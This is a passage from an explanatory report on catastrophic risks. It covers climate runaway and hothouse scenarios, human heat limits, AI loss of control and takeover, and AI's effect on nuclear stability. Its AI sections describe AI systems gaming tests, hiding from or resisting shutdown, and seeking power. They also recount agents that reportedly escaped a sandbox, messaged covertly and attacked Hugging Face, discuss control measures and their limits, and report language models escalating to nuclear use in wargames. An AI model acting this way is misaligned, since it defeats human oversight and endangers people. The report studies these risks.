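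### The moist greenhouse

A moist greenhouse is a very hot climate that stays below the radiation limit. Today, rising air gets so cold that most of its water condenses or freezes before reaching the stratosphere. As the climate warms, more water gets that far. In Goldblatt and Watson's simple model, raising the average surface temperature from 17 to 57 °C puts 21 times as much water into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light splits the water there, and the hydrogen escapes into space.

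A moist greenhouse would remove the oceans far too slowly to matter to people, but its heat would matter. Goldblatt and Watson cite a calculation that it would require more than 10,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, about 24 times the 2024 level. They think burning all conventional fossil fuel reserves would probably not raise carbon dioxide that high, though the exact amount of fuel is unknown, and other gases or cloud changes could add to the warming.

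The climate scientist James Hansen wrote in 2009 that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands and tar shale, would certainly turn the Earth into another Venus. Goldblatt and Watson think his warning makes physical sense only if it means a moist greenhouse, in which the oceans escape to space. Leconte and colleagues doubt that even this would happen, because the stratosphere in their simulations stayed cold and dry up to the start of a runaway greenhouse.

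### Is there a hothouse attractor?

Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, proposed a much milder danger that might be much closer. They suggested that warming of about 2 °C could push the Earth past a threshold beyond which its own feedbacks would keep heating it even if people cut their emissions. The result, "Hothouse Earth", would be much warmer than any period between ice ages in the past 1.2 million years.

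The argument depends on tipping elements, parts of the climate system that keep changing by themselves once warming passes a critical level. Melting of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, could weaken the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. Heat would then build up in the Southern Ocean and melt part of the ice in East Antarctica. Thawing permafrost and dying forests would meanwhile release carbon. Each change could help trigger the next, a process called a tipping cascade.

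The hard question is whether the feedbacks are strong enough. Steffen and colleagues estimated that with about 2 °C of warming, five carbon feedbacks would add 0.47 °C by 2100. More than half of this would come from land and sea absorbing a smaller share of emissions. Suppose that every degree of warming causes g degrees more, which in turn causes g² degrees more, and so on. If g is less than 1, an initial warming W grows to

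W(1 + g + g² + …) = W / (1 − g)

If 2 °C of warming causes another 0.47 °C in the first round of feedback, g is about 0.24, and warming would stop at about 2.6 °C. Warming would sustain itself only if g reached 1 over some range of temperatures. Steffen and colleagues think tipping cascades and slow feedbacks, many of which continue after 2100, might make this happen, but they did not show that it would.

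Ripple and colleagues, including three of the 2018 team, have since updated the case. They say the Earth could enter a hothouse trajectory within decades, though the hothouse state it might lead to would come much later. Of 16 major tipping elements, they say 10 could add to global warming. They put the Greenland ice sheet's threshold between 0.8 and 3.4 °C of warming, and today's warming is already within that range. They also cite modelling in which temporarily overshooting the temperature target raised the risk of tipping by up to 72%.

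Even so, they say that scientists can't say precisely whether a hothouse trajectory is close. One of them, Nico Wunderling, told Eos that warming beyond 2 °C would enter a "high-risk zone" for tipping elements (*Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*). Another, Rockström, accepts in *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* (2025) that the Earth's feedbacks still dampen change.

Armstrong McKay's *Holocene stability*, a preprint posted for discussion in July 2026, finds too little evidence that either the Holocene or a hothouse Earth is an attractor, a state the climate tends to return to after small disturbances. Many researchers treat the Holocene, the mild period of about 12,000 years in which people developed farming, as an attractor that warming could push the Earth out of. But slow changes in the Earth's orbit happened to be small during the Holocene, which could explain its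 stability without an attractor. The timing of feedbacks left over from the last ice age could also explain it.

He also finds the feedbacks too weak. Two assessments estimate the effect of triggering every climate tipping point in a world already 3 °C warmer. One implies between 0.1 °C of cooling and 0.59 °C of extra warming over centuries to millennia, and the other implies about 0.24 °C of extra warming by 2300. Some forests now absorb less carbon than before, but land and sea together still remove roughly the same share of emissions. Several climate models have a second, hotter stable state, but they leave out important processes, and researchers would need to find the same state in several detailed models of today's Earth.

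This is one scientist's preprint, but he takes tipping points seriously. Ripple and colleagues took many of their thresholds from his earlier work and thanked him for reviewing a draft. His case against treating the attractor as established is convincing on present numbers. It is less reassuring about how long the changes would last, because the loss of ice sheets and the extra carbon dioxide could persist for many thousands of years whether or not an attractor exists.

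### Clouds that might suddenly break up

The loss of stratocumulus clouds could add far more heat than the feedbacks in Steffen and colleagues' estimate. These clouds form low, bright sheets over large areas of subtropical ocean. Their tops cool by sending heat upwards, and the cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, bringing up the moisture that maintains the cloud. More greenhouse gas above the cloud weakens this cooling, so less moisture reaches the cloud.

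In 2019 Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel simulated a small patch of stratocumulus cloud in fine detail. At about 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level, the sheet broke into scattered clouds. They estimated that this loss would warm the planet by a further 8 °C. The sheet re-formed only after carbon dioxide had fallen far below that level.

If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3 °C of warming, the rise from a preindustrial 280 ppm to 1,300 ppm would cause about 6.6 °C. Losing the clouds would add 8 °C, bringing the total to nearly 15 °C. That would be a catastrophe, but probably not a runaway, because removing all low cloud would supply only 25 of the 45 extra watts per square metre that Goldblatt and Watson say a runaway would need. The 1,300 ppm threshold is very uncertain because the team represented the rest of the tropics crudely. When they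 allowed for a weakening of the large-scale circulation, the clouds survived to a considerably higher concentration.

### How much heat can people endure?

People cool themselves by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Skin is normally at about 35 °C. If the wet-bulb temperature stays above that for several hours, even a healthy person resting in the shade cannot lose enough heat and will probably die.

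In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would start to pass this limit with about 7 °C of global warming. With 11 to 12 °C, most of the places where people now live would pass it. Later laboratory experiments at Pennsylvania State University suggest that heat becomes dangerous at lower temperatures. The body temperature of young, healthy volunteers began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of about 31 °C in humid air, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in hot, dry air. Older people and outdoor workers would be at risk at even lower temperatures.

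Mountains, high latitudes and some cool coasts would stay below these limits long after the tropical lowlands had become deadly, and people elsewhere could shelter in cooled buildings as long as they had electricity. Extreme heat would therefore shrink and divide the habitable area before eliminating it.

### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even human extinction, and called the subject dangerously underexplored. They wanted researchers to study the worst cases, including warming well above 3 °C, but did not claim that extinction was likely.

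In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that such outcomes deserve study but denied that researchers neglect them. They noted that climate assessments already rely heavily on a scenario with extremely high emissions. Kemp, Xu and colleagues described the risks as "neglected, plausible, and safe to study" in the title of their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022). Both sides may have a point, because a study can assume very high emissions without asking whether societies would survive the warming.

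Ord, MacAskill and the researcher John Halstead consider it very unlikely that heat alone would kill everyone. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even with 20 °C of warming, many coastal areas and some highlands would never pass the lethal limit of heat and humidity. MacAskill thinks farming could continue in many places even with 15 °C of warming. Halstead adds that emissions are unlikely to follow the worst scenarios, and that mammals flourished in climates much hotter than ours.

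Their argument is strong against direct extinction, since survivors would need only a few cool, fertile regions. It is weaker against collapse, because Eocene mammals had much longer to adapt and did not depend on power grids or the international grain trade. The chance of extreme warming is also hard to estimate. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that extreme outcomes seemed less probable after the latest major assessment put the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 2.5–4 °C, a narrower range than before. Ripple and colleagues think that warming could still exceed 4.5 °C.

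### How warming could contribute indirectly

Much of Kemp and colleagues' concern is that warming could weaken societies before another shock arrives. Failed harvests, flooded deltas and forced migration could bring down governments or lead to conflict between nuclear-armed neighbours. Steffen and colleagues expect a hothouse trajectory to reduce world food production substantially, because the climate would warm faster than farmers could adapt. They add that severe regional droughts have often accompanied the decline of societies in the past 12,000 years, when global temperatures varied by only about 1 °C either way.

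Warming could also make another disaster harder to survive. If farmers had moved much of the world's grain production north into Canada and Siberia, a nuclear winter would hit those fields especially hard. Once the soot cleared, the carbon dioxide would still be in the air, and survivors would go from extreme cold back to extreme heat.

Lasting warming could raise the risk of extinction even if the heat itself never killed the last survivors. In the earlier model of collapse and recovery, which uses invented probabilities, civilisation's risk of eventual extinction would rise from 16% to 32% if warming doubled the chance of collapse and halved the chance of recovery.

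Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth with reflective particles in the stratosphere, could create a further danger. If a war or pandemic interrupted the programme, the particles would fall out within a few years. Decades of suppressed warming would then return quickly, while survivors were trying to restore their farms and power supplies.

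## How could AI cause human extinction or permanent loss of control?

AI could cause human extinction if people built systems that were more capable than humans, had goals that conflicted with human goals and became too powerful to stop. A less extreme outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. People might survive long after losing control, much as chimpanzees live in a world that humans run. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) lists irreversible loss of human control among the risks of AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and says that researchers do not agree on how to manage such risks.

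Unlike the physical effects of nuclear war or climate extremes, a capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's might hide, copy itself or work against anyone trying to switch it off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it.

### The argument in five premises

Carlsmith sets out six premises that end with humanity permanently losing power to AI systems. Here is a shorter version, with extinction added as a last step:

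1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans using an accurate picture of the world.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Those systems will have an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. People will fail to correct or stop them.
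5. Humanity will then die out, either because the systems aim to kill everyone or because they destroy what people need while pursuing something else.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the much stronger conclusion that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task). Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks AI systems might well try to take power and fail.

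Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of five conditional probabilities. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance should give the conclusion about 33%, and someone who gives each premise 60% should give it about 8%.

Carlsmith warns that this method can mislead. People may assign too low a probability to later premises because they struggle to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. They also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so a longer list tends to produce a lower final estimate. A catastrophe could also happen even if one premise were false. For example, a system might escape from a laboratory that never meant to release it.

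### Will AI systems become more capable than people?

One common argument for caution about AI compares humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on human decisions, apparently because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People also choose how to build AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

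The physical limits of the brain are a better reason to expect more capable machines. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while a modern computer chip can run about 2 billion cycles per second. The skull also limits the brain's size, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons show that human ability is far below a natural maximum, but not when anyone will build more capable machines.

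The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that AI should be compared with people who use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that it will not be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their tools. In their view, AI would be another tool, and people would become more powerful as it did.

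This works only while the people in such a partnership still contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor mention chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move, but they expect few real-world tasks to become like it. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects their view that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The two sides are closer on superintelligence than this suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They mainly doubt that capable systems must become powerful ones.

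### Will their goals differ from ours?

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it acts against their intentions. Developers train a modern system by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Losing the Future*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say they know of no law by which this process tends to produce a caring system. Carlsmith adds that making something work is usually easier than making it work safely, just as people could build planes before they could build reliable ones.

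Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to learn from AI failures, as they did from plane crashes. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system would have to succeed at many small jobs before anybody trusted it with important ones. This is a good answer to the famous thought experiment in which an AI system takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, because a system that misunderstood orders so badly would have failed much earlier.

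The answer is weaker if a system behaves well only during tests. Carlsmith retells an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to keep simulated organisms from multiplying too fast. After every mutation, his program measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment. Ofria then randomised the test to make it hard to detect. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

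Although these organisms understood nothing, deleting those that failed the test was enough to favour ones that passed without having the property Ofria wanted. Training could likewise favour AI systems that behave well when they detect a test, and a system that understood its situation could do this far more flexibly.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Testers can look inside an AI system, unlike a human suspect's mind, and can use other AI systems to help detect deception. Looking inside is only as useful as researchers' ability to interpret what they find. Carlsmith worries that developers can train systems to do many things without understanding how the systems do them.

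The second premise therefore looks likely if it means only that some systems will have unintended goals. It is less clear that those goals would be lasting and far-reaching enough to lead a system to seek power.

### Will they seek power, and get it?

Almost any long-term project goes better with more money, computers and freedom from interference. An AI system could seek these things without hating people, and might harm people only because they were in its way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) states the premise that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

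The incentive is weaker for a system that handles one narrow task or plans only a few minutes ahead. Carlsmith considers such systems a possible safeguard, but he expects developers to have strong reasons to build systems that plan, because many useful jobs seem to require planning.

An AI system that sought power would also find it hard to get. Even if it outperformed every individual human, it might lose to a large organisation with good technology, including AI systems that worked as intended. Banks, laboratories and governments would watch for suspicious activity. Some routes to power, such as building new factories, would take time and be hard to hide. But a system might also gain influence peacefully and legally, by earning money from useful services.

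Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on denying AI systems power, whatever the systems' goals. Their proposals include:

- giving each system access only to what its task requires, a rule that computer security experts call least privilege;
- installing automatic "circuit breakers" that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit;
- making actions reversible where possible;
- auditing systems before and during use, and monitoring what they do.

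They don't want a person to approve every action. They argue that reviewers would soon start approving everything without looking, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival.

They also expect competition to reward control, because unreliable systems are bad for business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, had the best safety record, while Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is their counterexample. Companies competed to build more compelling feeds, but the harm was hard to trace to any one product, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on them.

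Carlsmith agrees that incentives often favour safety. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion in direct costs, and a firm that knew its AI system would turn against it would have a strong reason to keep the system switched off. He worries more about systems that behave well enough to seem worth the risk. A developer might believe such a system was safe, or use it because a competitor was about to release something similar.

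Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis. This is a large gap, because armed forces have dangerous equipment and strong reasons to act faster than an opponent. The AI Futures Project disputes their more basic claim that control can make AI safe enough without alignment. For instance, least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs, restricts the system only while its owners choose to apply it. As systems improve, owners will gain more from giving them wider access.

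### Can people correct the problem in time?

Early AI systems might lie, break out of a test environment or take resources without permission while they were still weak enough for people to stop them. Carlsmith calls such events warning shots. If progress is gradual, people should see several of them before any system can do irreversible harm. Some writers find this reassuring, because people who kept seeing dangerous failures would presumably not continue as before.

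Carlsmith gives three reasons for doubt. First, people may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or may fix only the symptoms. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. Second, more capable systems may misbehave less often because they are better at predicting when they would get caught, so fewer incidents would not prove that the systems were safer. Third, some companies or governments might accept the danger for profit or military advantage, even if everyone knew about it.

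He compares the situation with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide in 1896 and had begun to agree on the danger by the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote. Yet societies have held back from other technologies. Accidents turned several countries away from nuclear power, and ethical objections have kept scientists from cloning people. A frightening enough AI failure could lead to bans that seem politically impossible today.

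An incident in July 2026 gave a real warning about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), two OpenAI models got out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been communicating secretly through message boards. One wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible.

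The incident supports the third premise on a small scale. The message suggests that the agents were stuck on a task and broke out because unauthorized access looked useful for finishing it. The incident also exposes a weakness in the idea that AI systems must earn trust before they can do serious harm, because these agents attacked another company while still being tested. Carlsmith had anticipated this possibility and called it "unintentional deployment".

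But the incident is poor evidence about extinction. The agents were looking for an answer online, not following a long-term plan to gain power, and breaking into a company's computers is far short of controlling the physical systems that keep people alive. The agents also failed to stay hidden, since OpenAI employees later revealed that their company's systems were responsible.

### Losing control without a takeover

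People might also hand over control little by little, without any AI system having to deceive or fight them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits Kulveit and colleagues with introducing this idea in 2025 as "gradual disempowerment".

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did most of the work, the thinking and the fighting, institutions could keep running without human cooperation. People might still vote and own shares, but they would have much less power to punish a government or company that ignored them.

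A government that gets most of its income from taxes on wages, for example, has a strong interest in keeping people educated, healthy and employed. If automation shifted most of its income to taxes on a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies and less to please its citizens. Some countries that depend on oil revenue have a similar problem, although their rulers still need people to run the state.

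If people lost control in one area, they could lose it in others too. Companies that grew rich through AI could shape news and entertainment, which would influence elections, and the winners could then write laws that favoured more automation. Each decision to automate might look sensible at the time, since a firm or country that insisted on human decision-makers would fall behind. People would lose control through ordinary competition, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

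If these effects reinforced one another strongly enough, human powerlessness would be an attractor in the strict sense. There might be a threshold of human influence, like the climate threshold between a warm Earth and a frozen one, below which each loss of influence would make the next more likely. As long as people stayed above it, they would have enough influence to win back what they had lost. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists, or where it would be.

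*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and huge investments, all of which need a fairly stable society. Mass unemployment or political revolt could stop progress before people had lost the power to change course. But the disruption would protect people only if it came early enough, and it could itself cause a collapse.

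Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to cause slow social damage by worsening inequality, concentrating power and weakening democracy, and they think these dangers deserve more attention than an AI takeover. They think the damage is unlikely to be existential, because they expect people and organisations to remain the ones using AI to advance their own interests. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would still make the decisions after machines had taken over most of the work.

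### Could AI kill everyone?

An AI takeover, whether sudden or gradual, would not necessarily end in human extinction. In 2025, RAND examined whether AI could cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

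The team examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

| Threat | Could AI use it to kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | Some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | Communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle |
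| Faster ordinary warming | No | People would move to places that remained habitable |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Yes, if AI could carry it out undetected | No habitable refuge might remain |

The hypothesis did not fully hold, because the team could describe a way AI might cause extinction for two of the threats. Vermeer emphasises that each would be immensely difficult and that neither could happen by accident.

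The team concluded that an AI system would need four capabilities. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because it would still need to kill the last survivors after society had broken down. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would also help against other threats, such as better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons.

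Critics of the RAND study reply that an AI system could take control long before it was able to kill everyone. Conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population. In May 1940, the Netherlands, with a population of about 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had similarly broken human resistance could take centuries to kill everyone, and could use methods that RAND did not consider.

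Even a small constant risk of extinction adds up over enough centuries. People who control their own future can try to lower that risk, but they might be unable to if they lost control.

Over a long period of AI control, RAND's first requirement, that the system must aim at extinction, also becomes less necessary. Humans have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing their habitat. AI systems that kept expanding their power stations and factories could take the land, water and energy people needed, and might not care enough to leave some. Carlsmith lists both this kind of indifference and deliberate attack as possible dangers to human survival.

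RAND and its critics can both be right, because they address different questions. RAND's findings suggest that even a hostile and capable AI system would have difficulty causing extinction quickly. The critics describe what could happen after people had lost control, but do not show that people would lose it. An AI system would have to acquire much of what RAND lists, including physical power and independence from human workers, before it could secure lasting control.

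### Why recovery would be harder than after a war

After a nuclear war ended, survivors would face hunger and cold, but nothing would be trying to stop them from rebuilding. After an AI takeover, the systems responsible might still be operating, watching for new power stations or radio signals and destroying whatever looked like a threat.

Unlike a preindustrial society, AI systems that already had surveillance and weapons across the world could enforce a ban on rebuilding. They could also keep the same goal for much longer than a human government, whose members grow old and die.

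Carlsmith describes an AI system that has made so many copies of itself that people could remove it only by doing something extreme, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. A collapse of industrial civilisation might have much the same effect, because data centres and the AI systems in them would stop working without electricity and spare parts. To survive the collapse, AI systems would need their own power stations, mines and chip factories, and robots to run and repair them. Carlsmith notes that people have an advantage here because the world's infrastructure was built mainly for human use.

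An AI system that destroyed society before it could operate without people would destroy itself too, and leave survivors in much the same position as after a war. A system that planned carefully would have reason to keep people alive and working until it could replace them. The risk that AI permanently prevents recovery depends less on how intelligent it becomes than on how much of the physical economy can run without people.

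The earlier model of collapse and recovery shows how important this is. In that model, survivors of a collapse had an invented 0.5% chance of dying out each century. Suppose that they cannot rebuild while the AI systems are running, and that the systems have a chance f of breaking down for good in each century. The chance that the survivors die out first is about

0.005 / (0.005 + f)

If the AI systems have a 50% chance of breaking down each century, the survivors have a 1% chance of dying out first. The survivors' chance of dying out first rises to 33% if the systems have a 1% chance of breaking down each century, and to 98% if they have a 0.01% chance. These figures assume that the systems only prevent rebuilding. The risk would be higher if they also hunted the survivors or took their farmland.

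Extinction caused by AI could also leave the world in a very different state from extinction caused by war. In the model of civilisation at the start of this report, extinction meant that technological capability, *a*, fell to zero. If AI systems outlived humanity and went on using energy and materials, *a* would stay high and might keep rising. The list of value systems that hold power, *p*, would still be meaningful, but it would no longer include human values.

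| Outcome | Capability (*a*) | Who holds power | Could human-run industry return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War leaves survivors without industry | Low | Surviving people | Probably |
| War kills everyone | 0 | Nobody | No |
| People survive but permanently lose control | High | AI systems | No |
| AI systems outlive humanity | High | AI systems | No |
| AI systems kill everyone and then break down | 0 | Nobody | No |

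Yudkowsky and Soares fear the fourth of these outcomes. They imagine that ten thousand years from now, machines might be collecting the energy of every star within thousands of light years, with nobody there to be happy about it. They think such machines would probably have no use for consciousness, though they call this a guess. Any claim that extinction limits future suffering depends partly on whether AI successors could suffer.

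This outcome might not last either. Several AI systems might share power after human extinction, and they could fight one another or gradually change their goals. If they destroyed themselves, *a* would fall to zero, perhaps millions of years after the last human died.

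## Could AI make nuclear war more likely?

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if people kept control of every weapon. Lohn and Geist (2018) were early to make this argument, in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* According to the announcement of their RAND research, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), the main hazard is people taking risks that AI has encouraged, rather than a doomsday machine. AI could encourage such risks by producing false or hurried warnings, by exposing the weapons a country relies on for retaliation, by giving bad advice in a crisis, or by making a rival's progress look intolerable.

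### False alarms and lost time

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Leaders who want to fire before an attack destroys their own missiles must decide within that time. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that this was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

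AI might have caught that mistake by comparing the satellite data with other sensors. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a system on, so developers would have to use simulations. The system could still make errors in conditions they had not thought of.

The risk also depends on how much people trust the system. Suppose an old system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and leaders have a 0.1% chance of launching in response. The risk of an accidental war is then 1 in 10,000 per year. If an AI system gives only one false alarm per century, but leaders trust it more because of its good record and have a 5% chance of launching, the risk is 1 in 2,000 per year, five times as high. These numbers are invented, but trust could plausibly grow faster than accuracy.

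Faster analysis by AI should give leaders more time to think, unless armed forces use the time saved to act sooner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people.

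A state might want less human control over its nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less power to call them off. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack could find such automation attractive.

However, a country whose weapons can survive an attack doesn't have to act on a warning and can wait until something explodes. The danger of a false alarm therefore depends largely on whether leaders believe they can safely wait. Liao also concedes that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war are still lacking.

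### Finding the weapons meant for retaliation

During the Cold War, each superpower expected an attack to bring a devastating reply. Submarines and mobile launchers make that reply possible because they are hard to find. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses tracking and targeting as one of its two main examples of how AI could affect that risk. SpaceWar's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* describes an American project from the 1980s that tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans.

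Modern AI systems could search satellite images, radio signals and underwater sound for patterns that people would miss. But an attacker would have to find nearly every launcher. If an attacker destroys each of a country's n launchers with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ. With 100 launchers and a 95% chance for each, that is about 0.6%, and five launchers would survive on average. Even at 99% each, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. A single missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

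The calculation would be less reassuring if one breakthrough, such as a new way of detecting submarines, exposed all of them at once. The attacker would still have to strike them at nearly the same time, and could not rehearse the whole attack. The defender could also use AI to design decoys or choose less predictable routes. A successful disarming strike therefore looks unlikely, at least against a large and varied force.

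A government that feared its rival could track its launchers might keep them on higher alert, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrived. These changes would make the false alarms described above much more dangerous, even if the rival could not track the launchers.

Better intelligence could also calm a crisis, for instance by showing that an opponent's forces were not preparing to attack. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) includes a chapter on using machine learning to verify arms control. Software that counted launchers in satellite images could help check that a country was keeping to an agreed limit, but it might also help an attacker find the launchers.

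### Advice from language models in a crisis

Geist and Lohn's other main example was AI as a trusted adviser on whether to escalate. This was speculation in 2018, but researchers have since tested language models in many simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran early wargames in which language models governed invented nations. Most of the models escalated. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models tested are now several generations old.

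Kenneth Payne of King's College London used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

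At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic strike, a large attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
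|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, but in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. This rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of being replaced by a more severe action than the one the model chose, and the opponent was not told that the change was an accident.

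GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. A developer who tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safe. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time in response to nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

The design of the games is a good reason not to treat these percentages as forecasts. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. A model that used nuclear weapons could therefore win without facing anything like the loss of its own cities. The scenarios also drew on the early Cold War, and the models were told that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same situations, so the framing cannot fully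 explain the results. He accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings statistically, and that newer models may behave differently.

A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of a game to win. It used 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, varied the countries and wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model.

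The answers were unstable too. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three became more likely to choose them when sentences about threats to national survival and possible nuclear strikes were added. So it is hard to say that a model has a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. This weakens any prediction drawn from Payne's games, but it would also be a serious fault in an adviser. An official who asked only once might mistake the answer for a considered judgement, when asking again could have produced a different one.

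An official could also ignore the advice. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The main gap between these experiments and a real crisis is that none tested what human leaders would do with a model's recommendation. A model used carefully might even help prevent a war by suggesting innocent explanations for an opponent's behaviour. In one of Payne's games, Claude de-escalated after noting that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike.

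### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

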